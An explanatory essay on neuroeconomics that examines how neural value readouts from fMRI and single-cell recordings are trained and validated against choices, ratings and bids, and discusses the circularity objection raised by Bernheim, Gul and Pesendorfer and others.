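# Validating neural measures of value against choice: the circularity problem and the proposed ways out

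## What a neural value readout is and what it may be measuring

A neural value readout is a number computed from recorded brain activity and used to estimate how much a person or animal values an option. Suppose a woman in a brain scanner sees a picture of a bag of crisps. A statistical model, called the decoder, converts the recording of her brain activity into a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. She then sees a picture of an apple, and the score is 0.48. The experimenters conclude that she values the crisps more than the apple.

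To build the decoder, the experimenters showed her many other snacks, recorded which ones she chose or how highly she rated them, and adjusted the model until its output matched these answers, which are called its labels. To validate the readout, they compare it with a criterion, usually more of her choices or ratings. Critics object that nobody can show that the readout tracks her preferences better than the behaviour used to build and test it. The strength of this objection depends on what the readout is supposed to estimate.

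### Recording methods and brain regions

Most of this research belongs to neuroeconomics, a field that combines economics, psychology and neuroscience and has developed since the late 1990s. Researchers record brain activity in several ways. A fine electrode placed beside a nerve cell detects each electrical pulse the cell fires, which lets researchers track its firing rate from moment to moment. Because the electrode has to go into the brain, nearly all such recordings come from animals. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp with equally precise timing, but it shows only roughly where in the brain a signal arises.

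Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method in the example, locates brain activity to within a few millimetres without surgery, but it measures that activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner registers the change in blood oxygen, called the BOLD signal. This signal peaks several seconds after the nerve cells were active, and each measurement pools the activity of a very large number of cells.

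Three regions recur in the literature: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes; the adjoining orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets; and the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that is part of the ventral striatum. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, summarize evidence linking activity in the two cortical regions and the striatum to value. This activity rises with sums of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, and the attractiveness of faces and landscapes. When people had to trade money against the sight of attractive faces, activity at the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which they traded one for the other. Many neuroeconomists infer that the brain values different kinds of goods on a single scale, a "common currency", but Walasek and Brown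 doubt this.

It has been easier to find brain regions that respond to value than to work out what those regions do. In *Representations of Value in the Brain*, Stott and Redish (2015) welcome a primate study in which Strait and colleagues found overlapping value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, but they add that it is still unclear how and where the brain codes value.

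### Utility as a description of choice

Economists used the concept of utility long before anyone looked for it in the brain, and on the usual modern reading it need not exist there. The theory of revealed preference starts from choices. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had an orange, economists say she prefers the apple. Suppose her choices settle every pair of options and are transitive, meaning that if she takes the apple over the orange and the orange over the pear, she also takes the apple over the pear. An economist can then write down a function *u* such that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and can describe her as choosing as if she were maximizing *u*.

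Any numbers in the right order describe her choices equally well. The apple, the orange and the pear could be assigned 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and −4, so the distances between the numbers mean nothing. Saying that she chooses "as if" she were maximizing utility also leaves open how she arrives at her choices. A shopper who mechanically followed a ranked list written by her sister would have a utility function too.

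Neuroeconomists usually claim more than this. In *Neurobiology of Economic Choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2011) argues that the brain computes and compares values, citing evidence from several methods in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In one experiment, monkeys chose between two kinds of juice while electrodes recorded from single orbitofrontal cells. The cells' firing rates tracked how much a juice was worth to the animal, as inferred from its choices, and did not change when the experimenters offered other juices. Some neuroscientists dispute the conclusion, arguing that a brain could learn directly which action to take in which situation without assigning values to the options. If they are right, a decoder might still predict choices very well, but its output would be value only in the economist's sense of a summary of choice and would not correspond to any process of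 valuing.

Even researchers who accept that the brain computes values have to infer them from behaviour. They estimate a quantity called subjective value from choices, ratings or bids, then look for it in neural recordings. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz writes on his web page *subjective value choice* that nobody can measure value, and that an observer can only estimate it from the choices he sees.

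### Which value, if it is value at all

The term "subjective value" can refer to several quantities within a single decision. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, distinguish the value of an outcome (winning 50 euros), the value of an option (a gamble with an even chance of winning 50 euros) and the difference in value between that option and its alternative. In many experiments the alternative to the gamble is getting nothing, which has a value of zero, so the option's value equals the difference. The two are no longer equal when both options are worth something. If the crisps are worth 7 to the woman in the scanner and the apple is worth 6, a readout of the crisps' value should be high and a readout of the difference should be close to zero.

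Effort adds a further complication. *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* (Rangel and Clithero, 2014) describes a task in which a person sees a food and the work required to get it, such as squeezing a handgrip hard enough for long enough, and answers yes or no. In the paper's model, the stimulus value is the expected benefit of consuming the food, the action cost is the unpleasantness of the work, and the action value combines the two. Price, delay and risk count towards the stimulus value. If someone refuses crisps because of the handgrip, her refusal is good evidence that the action value is low, but very little evidence of how much she wants the crisps.

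A brain signal that rises with value may also reflect something else. According to *The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014), it may reflect which outcome is on offer, the information a stimulus carries, changes in the body, preparation for movement, or salience, which is how strongly something attracts attention whether it is good or bad. Rangel and Clithero add the prediction error, which is the difference between what a person expected and what they now stand to get. A better-than-average snack has a high value and also produces a positive prediction error, and in some experimental designs the two quantities are perfectly correlated.

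Experimenters can design studies to rule out some of these rival explanations. If they mix disgusting foods with delicious ones, a value signal should rise steadily from the worst food to the best, whereas arousal and attention should be high at both ends and low in the middle. They can also add trials in which the person sees the same foods but makes no choice. Rangel and Clithero reason that a direct emotional reaction to the food should appear in these trials too, but the stimulus value that guides choice should not. Such controls are needed because signals that don't measure value can still correlate with it. Rangel and Clithero cite a study in which even the electrical activity of neck and jaw muscles correlated with value during a simple choice, which might be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a person will choose.

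### Four possible targets

Even a readout that passes all these controls could be measuring any of several different things. Suppose the woman leaves the scanner and finds four snacks on a table. She takes the crisps, which are nearest. She wanted the chocolate more, and would have taken it if she had looked along the table. She would enjoy the pear most, but she has never tasted that variety and expects little of it. If she had seen her latest blood test results and had an hour to think about them, she would have chosen the nuts.

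A readout of her next choice should rank the crisps first. A readout of her underlying preference, meaning her actual ranking of the options, which her choice can fail to reflect, should rank the chocolate first. A readout of how much she will enjoy the outcome should rank the pear first, and a readout of what she would endorse on reflection should rank the nuts first. All four readouts would be working correctly, even though each ranks a different option first.

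Not everybody will accept all four as real quantities. An economist who treats preference as only a summary of choices sees no need for an underlying preference that the woman's hand failed to carry out, although he may admit that the crisps were a slip if she takes the chocolate the next twenty times. Considered judgement is usually hypothetical, since people seldom get the information and the time to think. Enjoyment is the easiest to define, because it is an event that happens when she eats, but an experimenter can record it only while she is eating, and a readout taken as she looks at a picture can at best forecast it.

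The evidence suggests that the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex depends on the decision a person is making at the time. In *Can we have a second helping?* (2022), a preregistered replication, participants in a scanner rated foods for taste and separately reported how they would choose among them. Activity in the region correlated more strongly with these reported choices while participants were deciding than while they were rating taste. This was true both of people who exercised self-control and of people who did not. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* describes an experiment with everyday items in which the researchers changed the participants' goal. Activity in the region tracked how useful an item was for the current goal and was unrelated to its value for other goals.

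Both findings fit a signal that serves the current choice. This makes it risky to treat a single recording as a measure of a lasting preference, since the signal may differ when the same person looks at the same object for a different purpose. The signal may still reflect lasting preferences, because people act partly on them in most ordinary choices.

### How definitions of value come apart

Animals cannot say what they would endorse, but the definitions of value that scientists use for them also diverge. O'Doherty compares three definitions, in which the more valuable good is the one an individual chooses, the one the individual will work harder for (for instance, by pressing a lever more often), or the one a person says she finds more pleasant. These definitions usually agree. For example, a hungry person picks the food she likes, will go to some trouble for it, and says it is good. O'Doherty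 gives habit as a case where they disagree.

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which depend on what the outcome is worth at present, from habitual ones, which a familiar situation sets off whether or not the outcome is still worth having; O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, review the evidence that the brain uses both kinds of control. The standard test for telling them apart has three stages:

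1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters devalue the food, for example by letting the rat eat it until it will eat no more.
3. The rat goes back to the lever with the food supply switched off. It therefore cannot discover at the lever that the food has lost its appeal, and has to act on what it already knows.

A rat whose pressing is goal-directed now presses less. After long training, however, a rat may press about as much as before for a food it would not eat if someone put it in the cage. The food is still valuable to this rat if we measure value by work, but worth almost nothing if we measure it by what the rat would eat.

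*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an fMRI study in which Valentin and colleagues ran the procedure on people. They taught volunteers two actions that earned two different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they wanted no more. The volunteers took the action that led to that food less often, and the BOLD signal in part of the orbitofrontal cortex fell for the same action. This is good evidence that the region responds to the current worth of an outcome. It doesn't show whether a readout from the region would follow preference or behaviour when the two conflict, because they changed together in these moderately trained volunteers. Testing that would require a volunteer with so much practice that she kept working for a food she no longer wanted.

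Disagreement can also have sources other than habit. *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes* (Redish, Schultheiss and Carter, 2016) reports that revealed preference, willingness to pay and approach or avoidance can rank the same options in incompatible orders. This doesn't show how common such conflicts are, and the design of typical laboratory tasks keeps habit out. Rangel and Clithero confine their account to goal-directed choices that are fairly new to the person making them. A decoder trained under those conditions may do well in the laboratory, but habit may influence choices much more in a supermarket, where people buy the same things every week.

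### Why the target comes first

If a firm wants to predict what people will buy next from a vending machine, choice is the right criterion for judging a neural value readout. Using it is not circular, provided that the firm tests the readout on purchases that were not used to train the decoder. The readout should then capture the effects of habit and haste too. If a buyer is going to take the crisps because they are nearest, a readout that ranks the chocolate first is wrong.

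If the target is her underlying preference, the same disagreement could mean either that the readout failed or that she chose by mistake. An experimenter who counts every mismatch against the readout will give a perfect score only to one that reproduces all her mistakes, and will mark down one that correctly put the chocolate first. Her choice is still evidence of her preference, often strong evidence, because people mostly take what they want. But it no longer defines the right answer, so the experimenter needs some other reason to attribute a particular mismatch to her error rather than the decoder's. Some defenders of readouts hold that neural data themselves can provide that reason.

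Choice is also merely evidence of the remaining targets, enjoyment and considered judgement, and each has a more direct criterion. For enjoyment, it would be something like the woman's report while she eats, and experiments that separate wanting from liking give reason not to substitute her choice for that report. For considered judgement, it would be what she says after she has seen the blood test and thought it over. To claim that a readout tracks either target, an experimenter must collect that more direct evidence or show that choice is a good substitute for it in that setting.

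What a reported success means also depends on the target. Suppose a readout agrees with 80 per cent of a person's choices in new trials. That is its accuracy as a forecast of choice, but its accuracy as a measure of her underlying preference could be higher or lower, depending on how many of her choices were mistakes and whether the readout matched those mistakes. We can't determine either from the 80 per cent figure alone.

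## How a readout is trained and scored on choices

Experimenters train and score a decoder in four steps. They collect labels from a person's behaviour, select brain regions, fit the decoder, and test it on cases left out of the fitting, which gives an accuracy figure such as 80 per cent. All four steps use behaviour, although the behaviour that guides the selection of brain regions may come from other people in earlier experiments.

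### Collecting the labels

The simplest label is a choice. The experimenters show the woman two snacks and ask which she wants. At the end of the session they usually pick one pair at random and give her the snack she chose from it. Because any pair could be picked, she has a reason to choose carefully every time. But a choice shows only which snack she ranked higher, not by how much. Also, 100 snacks make 4,950 possible pairs, far more than anyone can judge in a session.

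Ratings are quicker. She gives each snack a number, say from −3 (strong dislike) to 3 (strong liking), so 100 snacks need only 100 answers. But nothing depends on her answers. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, cite a long line of survey research in which people answering hypothetical questions overstate what they would pay and favour options that look virtuous. If she thinks she ought to like nuts, she may rate them above the chocolate she would actually take.

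Bids combine the advantages of both, because each bid is a number and has consequences. Experimenters usually collect them with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, described in 1964, which has no rival bidders. The woman receives 4 euros and states the highest price she would pay for the crisps. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If it is no higher than her bid, she buys the crisps at that price. Otherwise, she gets no crisps and keeps her money.

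Her bid therefore determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the crisps are worth to her. Suppose that is 2 euros. If she bids 3, overbidding matters only when the price falls between 2 and 3. At 2.50, she would have to buy and would lose 50 cents. If she bids 1, underbidding matters only when the price falls between 1 and 2. At 1.50, she would miss a purchase that would have left her 50 cents better off. Bidding 2 avoids both losses, whatever the price.

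This reasoning assumes that she understands the rule and knows what the crisps are worth to her. Someone who treats the auction as haggling and always bids low will produce labels that are systematically too low. The auction removes a motive for misreporting, but a bid is still behaviour.

### Selecting brain regions

A scanner image divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, of which the grey matter contains about 45,000 at the resolution that Smith and colleagues used. To find the ones that respond to value, researchers usually turn the decoder's problem round and predict brain activity from behaviour:

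activity = β × value + noise

Researchers estimate β for each voxel and keep the voxels where it is clearly different from zero. The values in the equation may be bids or ratings, but they often come from a model of the person's choices. Suppose a woman has chosen among gambles. The researcher assumes that she values a chance *p* of winning *x* euros at *p* × *x*^*r*, and searches for the *r* that best reproduces her choices. If *r* is 0.5, an even chance of 100 euros has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and 36 euros for certain has a value of 6. The researcher then puts 5 and 6 into the equation. These values are derived from her choices using a formula that may be wrong. If she gives extra weight to small chances, the formula will undervalue gambles with a small chance of winning, and the researcher may select voxels that fit the mistaken values.

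Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, report that this kind of analysis covers more than 200 datasets, and that activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex correlates with value no matter how economists estimate it. Someone who builds a readout from those two regions because of these results relies on the choices, ratings and bids of all the earlier participants.

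Another approach is to find each person's value areas with a separate task. In a 2011 experiment, Ifat Levy and colleagues had volunteers decide in the scanner whether to play various lotteries, and used the activity during those decisions to choose which areas to read later. Smith and colleagues instead started from the whole brain and used each volunteer's choices to select voxels. Their decoder was less accurate when they restricted it to the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. One reason they give for using the whole brain is that attention and arousal also correlate with value, so voxels that reflect them help with prediction. These are among the rival signals experimenters try to exclude when they want to measure value.

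### Fitting and testing a decoder: the snack experiment

The experiment by Smith, Bernheim and colleagues shows the remaining steps in detail. They published it in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2014, but the figures here come from the working paper.

Volunteers who had not eaten for four hours lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times. They knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end, but not that they would be asked to choose between snacks. After the scan, the experimenters showed them pairs of the snacks and asked them to choose one from each. In the main analysis, 17 volunteers chose from 50 pairs, with every snack in exactly one pair. They then rated all 100 snacks. The choices had to be a surprise because the study aimed to predict them from brain activity recorded while people were not choosing.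 If this works, economists could use it where they cannot observe choices, for example to estimate what people would pay to prevent damage to the environment.

For each pair, the experimenters labelled one snack the target and subtracted the brain's response to the other snack from its response to the target, voxel by voxel. The decoder multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a score *s*. It converts the score into a probability that the volunteer chose the target:

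P(target) = e^*s* / (1 + e^*s*)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a score of 1 gives 73 per cent and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting the decoder means finding weights that give high probabilities to the snacks the volunteer chose. Volunteers chose the snack on the left 53 per cent of the time. To keep the decoder from benefiting from this bias, the experimenters assigned the target label so that each volunteer had chosen the target in exactly half the pairs.

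With so many voxels and so few choices, it is easy to find weights that fit the choices but predict new ones badly. Almost any 48 voxels can be weighted to reproduce 48 choices perfectly. Smith and colleagues therefore kept only the 1 per cent of voxels whose responses best separated chosen snacks from rejected ones. They then fitted the weights with LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. On average, about 21 voxels had nonzero weights. The experimenters selected the voxels and fitted the weights on 48 pairs, then predicted the choices in the two pairs they had left out. They did this 25 times, leaving out a different two each time, to get a prediction for all 50.

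Across the 17 volunteers, the decoder picked the right snack in 61.3 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did significantly better than chance for nine volunteers, but not for the other eight.

Smith and colleagues checked the decoder's calibration as well as its success rate. A decoder is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. The expected success rate in the table is the average probability that the decoder gave to its predicted outcome. The slope is how many percentage points the actual success rate rose for each one-point increase in predicted probability, and would ideally be 1.

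| What the decoder predicted | Success rate | Expected success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the nine volunteers for whom it worked | 68.2% | 72.9% | 0.78 |
| Choices of the other eight | 53.5% | 72.6% | −0.02 |
| A group's average ratings of new snacks | 73% | 79% | 0.62 |
| Average ratings of new snacks by new people | 60.3% | 79.7% | 0.36 |

For the nine volunteers, a rise of 10 points in predicted probability went with a rise of about 8 points in how often the prediction came true, which is good for a task this hard. But Smith and colleagues selected these nine by their scores on the held-out choices, so the 68.2 per cent partly reflects luck. For a new volunteer, 61.3 per cent is the safer estimate. The decoder's predicted probabilities were just as high for the eight volunteers for whom it failed, so they did not distinguish the two groups. Smith and colleagues found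 no difference between the groups in attentiveness, strength of preference or head movement.

The lower half of the table concerns ratings, because the volunteers had seen different pairs and the experimenters could not average their choices. The decoder predicted whether a snack's average rating would fall above or below the median. For the last row, the experimenters fitted the decoder to 14 people and tested it on 13 others, and repeated this with 200 random divisions of the volunteers. Its predictions for new people were badly overconfident, with an average predicted probability of about 80 per cent and a success rate of 60 per cent.

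Smith and colleagues say they did not test whether neural data add anything to what people can report about themselves. This is a serious gap for anyone considering paying for a scanner. In 85 to 90 per cent of choices, the volunteers picked the snack they rated higher, a rate well above the decoder's even for the nine. The comparison is unfair to the decoder, since the volunteers rated the snacks after choosing and may have adjusted their ratings to match. A fair test would collect the ratings before the choices and measure whether adding brain activity improves the prediction.

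### How much of the error lies in the scanner

These scores are modest partly because fMRI is noisy. Webb and colleagues estimated the noise by reanalysing the 2011 data, in which 12 volunteers looked at 20 goods, including CDs, DVDs and lottery tickets. The scanner recorded 11 responses to each good over about an hour. The volunteers then chose between every possible pair of goods twice, and reversed their choice in 9.3 per cent of the pairs.

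Measurement error does more than blur a prediction. It also makes brain activity look less closely related to choice than it is. Suppose the true difference in activity between two goods is 1, but the scanner registers 4 for one such pair and −2 for another. The choices still follow the true difference, so they seem to respond only weakly to the recorded one. In an ordinary linear regression, the estimated slope shrinks by the factor

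variance of the signal / (variance of the signal + variance of the error)

and an error as variable as the signal itself therefore halves it. The decoder's equation is not linear, but the distortion runs in the same direction.

Webb and colleagues used the repeated choices to estimate the size of the measurement error. Each pair has only one neural measurement, so its error is the same on both occasions, while the randomness in choosing varies. If a volunteer goes against the neural measurement both times, the cause is probably measurement error, whereas a switch between the two choices probably reflects randomness in choosing. They estimated that the standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times that of the randomness in choosing. Its variance was therefore about 22 times as large, so measurement error accounted for over 95 per cent of the noise variance in the model. Correcting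 for it made the estimated relationship between brain activity and choice about five times as steep. Webb and colleagues call their estimate of the error an upper bound, because some goods appear in several pairs and the errors they share across those pairs inflate the estimate.

"Measurement error" here includes scanner noise, poor voxel selection, and changes in how much a volunteer wanted something between the scan and the choice. It would also include some mistakes in choosing. If a volunteer twice takes a CD because of its bright cover when she would rather have the DVD, the method treats the repeated mismatch between her choices and the neural measurement as a fault in the measurement. The estimate therefore shows how noisy fMRI is as a predictor of choice, but it does not show whether the choice or the neural measurement was closer to her preference.

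Webb and colleagues also compared brain activity with information that is easier to collect, namely the goods' prices and their star ratings on Amazon. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted 58 to 60 per cent of choices, prices and ratings predicted about 65 per cent, and all the information together predicted 70 to 71 per cent. These figures are for the same choices that were used for fitting, but Webb and colleagues report that the results held up when they set half the data aside. The five or six points added by brain activity suggest that it contains information about a person's own tastes that prices and public ratings miss. The comparison still doesn't fill the gap that Smith and colleagues left, because the star ratings came from other customers, not the volunteers.

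### Recent practice: decoding value from monkeys

Electrodes avoid much of this noise by recording individual cells. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, used such recordings to explore a brain-machine interface, a device that acts on signals from its user's brain. Most such devices decode intended movements, but Rouse and colleagues want one that could infer the user's goal and help the user achieve it.

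The data were existing recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys, averaging about 28 cells per session over 23 sessions. On each trial, a monkey looked at two pictures in turn, each worth between one and five drops of juice, and pressed a lever to choose one. The decoder received each cell's spike count in steps of 50 milliseconds, from shortly before the monkey looked at the second picture until 400 milliseconds afterwards.

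Rouse and colleagues trained the decoder to predict the monkeys' choices by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes guesses and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. A prediction scored 1 point if it matched the picture the monkey chose and 0 otherwise, even when that picture was worth less juice. Two standard decoders that learned directly from the choices as labels were equally accurate with the full recordings, but less accurate with only the early part of a trial.

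The decoder predicted choices almost perfectly on the trials used to train it, but its accuracy averaged a little over 70 per cent on held-out trials. On easy trials, in which one picture was worth far more juice, the monkeys picked the better picture nearly every time, but the decoder often failed to predict that they would.

On trials where both pictures were worth the same amount of juice, the decoder still predicted the monkey's choice better than chance. Rouse and colleagues conclude that it can detect trial-to-trial changes in the monkey's subjective sense of value. They may be right, but a decoder trained on choices will use anything in the recording that predicts the choice, including signs of a decision already under way or a consistent preference for one picture over another worth the same amount.

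A second test suggests that training on choices does limit what a decoder retains about value. Rouse and colleagues devised a task in which the decoder had to follow its guess with a sequence of actions. The decoder did well when the correct sequence depended on whether the monkey had chosen the first or second picture, but much worse when it depended on how many drops the chosen picture was worth. The drops version was harder anyway, because the decoder had to learn five sequences instead of two, but Rouse and colleagues attributed the poor result to the difficulty of recovering value from an internal representation that training had tuned to choice.

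### Two faults that share the name "circular"

Critics call this procedure circular, which can refer to two faults. One is building and testing a decoder on the same data, which neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping. The other is validating a readout against choice when the readout is supposed to measure something else.

Reusing data inflates a score even when the brain recording contains no information. If all 45,000 voxels held only noise, about 2,250 of them would still pass a test of association with the woman's choices at the usual 5 per cent level. If an experimenter picks the best of these using all 50 choices, and only then sets two choices aside for testing, those two have already influenced which voxels he kept, so the decoder will tend to predict them better than chance. He can avoid this by keeping the held-out choices out of every earlier step. Smith and colleagues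 selected voxels, set the LASSO penalty and fitted the weights afresh in each round, using only the 48 training pairs.

Even so, data can leak from training to test in less obvious ways. Smith and colleagues gave their first ten volunteers 200 pairs drawn at random, so the same snack appeared in several pairs, and the decoder predicted well over 80 per cent of held-out choices. They thought this was too good to be true and traced it to the repeated snacks. With 45,000 voxels, there is a good chance that for any given snack some voxel happened to respond to that snack alone. If a volunteer chose crisps over an apple and the apple over a pear in the training pairs, the decoder could give a high weight to the voxel for crisps and a low one to the voxel for pears. It would then predict crisps over pear in a held-out pair without any signal of value. The later volunteers therefore saw each snack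 in only one pair.

A common check is to shuffle the choices at random, rerun the whole analysis and see whether accuracy drops to 50 per cent. This can expose voxel selection that used the test data, but it would miss a decoder that recognizes individual options and has learned their ranking, because shuffled choices contain no consistent ranking to learn. It therefore also matters whether the options in the test appeared in training. In the monkey study they did, because the same 12 pictures were used throughout, and Rouse and colleagues leave tests with unfamiliar pictures to future work. Their held-out score shows that the decoder can predict choices in new trials with familiar pictures, but some of its success may come from recognizing those pictures.

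None of these precautions changes the criterion the decoder is scored against. Suppose the experimenters want to measure the woman's underlying preference, but in 10 of every 100 pairs she takes the snack in the brighter packet even though she would rather have the other. They split her choices into training and test pairs, with no snack appearing in both sets. The bright packets still influence her as much in the test pairs as in the training pairs. A decoder that responds to packets as she does can score 100 per cent, while one that tracks her preference perfectly scores 90. Collecting 10,000 choices instead of 100 reduces the risk of chance fits but leaves the two scores at 100 and 90.

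Smith and colleagues avoid this second fault because they aim only to predict choice. They say their method "reveals preferences" in the classic sense of identifying what a person would choose.

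## The circularity argument and its first replies

Some researchers want to use brain recordings both to predict choices and to detect when a person or animal has chosen something other than what it valued most. Padoa-Schioppa thinks neural data make this possible. The economist Douglas Bernheim, who later worked on the snack experiment, doubts it.

Padoa-Schioppa's 2011 review starts from an old complaint about utility. If behaviour is the only evidence of what people value, the claim that they choose what they value most is circular, because no choice could count against it. An economist may say that a shopper took an apple because she valued it most, but his only evidence is that she took it. Padoa-Schioppa argues that neuroscience breaks the circle. Once researchers have matched a brain signal to the values they infer from choices, they can use the signal as a second measure of value,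 which could later disagree with a choice.

However, Bernheim points out in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008) that researchers class a type of brain activity as pleasurable only because people keep choosing the options that produce it or report pleasure while it occurs. He accepts that neural methods may build on choices and reports, but he does not see how they could provide an independent measure of how well off people are.

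These statements address different problems, which makes them less directly opposed. Padoa-Schioppa is concerned with whether value can explain choice. If a brain signal rises with value and helps produce the choice, "she valued it more" means something besides "she chose it". Bernheim asks what evidence would justify believing the signal when it conflicts with the choice. Neuroscientists could solve the first problem without solving the second.

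The juice experiment with monkeys shows how much the neural measure depends on choice from the start. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, first used a monkey's choices to estimate that one unit of juice A was worth 4.1 units of juice B. They then looked for cells whose firing varied with value on that scale. Human studies usually follow the same order. Zheng and colleagues advise treating behavioural and neural measures as complementary rather than interchangeable.

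### Three conclusions from the same premises

The circularity argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can observe an underlying preference directly. The evidence for it is behaviour, such as choices, ratings, bids and reports.
2. Researchers take a brain signal to be a sign of value only because it accompanies such behaviour.
3. They fit the readout to this behaviour and score it against more of the same.
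4. When the readout and the behaviour disagree, no further evidence can show which of them is wrong.

If all four premises are true, nobody can show that a readout tracks preference better than choice does. The argument depends most on the fourth, because the first three describe ordinary practice and would not be a problem if researchers had another way to settle disagreements.

The stronger conclusion that the readout cannot be better than choice requires an extra, false premise: that a measure fitted to another measure inherits all its errors. Suppose a man guesses the weights of 100 parcels, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A formula fitted to his guesses, using each parcel's size and material, may come closer to the true weights than he does, because his errors partly cancel out. A readout could likewise be better than the choices it was fitted to, even if nobody could show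 it.

Some critics conclude instead that a readout should never overrule a choice. This is a claim about how to treat people, so it needs a moral premise. One candidate is that a person's choice should stand unless someone can show that another guide is better. Combined with the four premises above, that would be enough to reach the critics' conclusion. Another is that people have a right to make their own mistakes, in which case the choice should stand even if the readout were shown to be more accurate.

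Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the best-known sceptics among economists, make a different argument in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Harrison and Ross (2010) summarize it in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, economists try to predict how choices respond to incentives and opportunities, so their models should include variables that affect what a person chooses and leave out those that affect how she chooses it. Psychological findings may inspire a hypothesis, but they have no place in the model.

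This position fits the theory of revealed preference. If a preference is only a summary of choices, no readout could be more accurate than a complete record of them, just as no estimate of a football score could be more accurate than a count of the goals. But this definition leaves open whether the woman who took the crisps wanted the chocolate, because it applies the word "preference" only to what she chose.

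Harrison and Ross reject the ban on variables from inside the head as mere prejudice. They point out that Gul and Pesendorfer allow interest rates in their models, although an interest rate also summarizes a process, namely the transactions many people expect to make. They add that the most informative models of how people weigh the present against the future include a few variables describing the decision process. But they are also sceptical of much brain-scanning research, and criticize one study for drawing a sweeping conclusion about consumers from 26 people. They make a good case that economists may use neural data, but leave open whether such data could ever correct a choice.

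### Why the data do not settle what well-being is

Bernheim states his objection mathematically. Economists say that data identify a quantity if, given enough observations, only one value of it would fit the data. He asks whether brain recordings and reports of happiness together identify a person's well-being.

Let *E* be her environment, meaning everything outside her that shapes her experience, together with relevant facts about her past. The environment produces neural signals *s* = *S*(*E*). Her well-being *u* depends on these signals and perhaps also directly on the environment, for example because having autonomy colours an experience:

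*u* = *V*(*s*, *E*), so *u* = *U*(*E*) = *V*(*S*(*E*), *E*)

Her reported happiness *h* depends on her well-being, but possibly also on a sensation that happens to be prominent when someone asks her, or on what she is used to:

*h* = *R*(*u*, *s*, *E*), so *h* = *H*(*E*) = *R*(*U*(*E*), *S*(*E*), *E*)

Researchers can observe the reports *H* and parts of the neural signals *S*. They want to recover *U*, or at least its ranking of environments. Bernheim shows that they cannot do so without further assumptions, because any proposed *U* fits the data perfectly for some choice of the functions *V* and *R*, which nobody can observe.

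Suppose a woman reports a happiness of 6 on a beach holiday and 4 in a week at work, and a neural signal is 8 on the beach and 5 at work. The obvious interpretation is that she was better off on the beach, but someone could propose that her well-being was 3 on the beach and 9 at work. To fit the neural data, he says that well-being equals the signal plus a contribution from the environment that the signal misses. This contribution is −5 on the beach, where she felt useless, and +4 at work, where she had a purpose. To fit the reports, he says that she overstated her well-being by 3 on the beach, because people expect holidays to be fun, and understated it by 5 at work, because people expect work to be dull. Data from a third environment would not refute him, because he could choose new adjustments for it.

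Bernheim shows that this freedom remains even if well-being must respond to neural signals and reports must respond to well-being. In one version, each function is a sum of separate parts:

*V*(*s*, *E*) = *V*₁(*s*) + *V*₂(*E*)

*R*(*u*, *s*, *E*) = *R*₁(*u*) + *R*₂(*s*) + *R*₃(*E*)

Here *V*₂ and *R*₃ serve the same purpose as the adjustments in the example. For any proposed *U*, they can account for the difference between what the other parts predict and what the researchers observe.

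Assuming that reports depend only on well-being and always rise with it would remove the freedom. Reports would then rank environments correctly, but nobody would need the scanner. Bernheim also finds this assumption untenable, since people have to decide for themselves what a 4 out of 7 means and may use it for whatever is typical of their present circumstances. He considers other assumptions and rejects them all.

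His result concerns reports, but the same algebra applies to choices if the environment can also affect them directly, as when a woman takes the crisps because they are nearest. The result also undercuts a common defence of neural measures. Some happiness researchers argue that self-reports, bodily measurements and brain activity support one another because they are correlated. Bernheim calls this circular because the correlation shows only that the measures share something, which need not be well-being.

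He proves that data cannot identify well-being without assumptions. That is a weaker result than it may seem, since scientists need assumptions to measure almost anything. The useful part is his challenge to state and justify those assumptions. One candidate, narrower than those he discusses, is that a certain signal responds to how much a woman likes a snack but not to how near it is. If researchers had good reason to think this, and moving the snack closer changed her choice but not the signal, they would have some evidence that nearness had led her to make a mistake.

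The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics* (2011) that researchers need behavioural data to find out which regions signal value, and that this limits what the signals can add. Applying a decoder to new people, or to the same people later, does not remove this dependence on behavioural data. He also argues that neural recordings fit several accounts of how the brain produces a value signal, which may differ in how many stages and which regions they involve.

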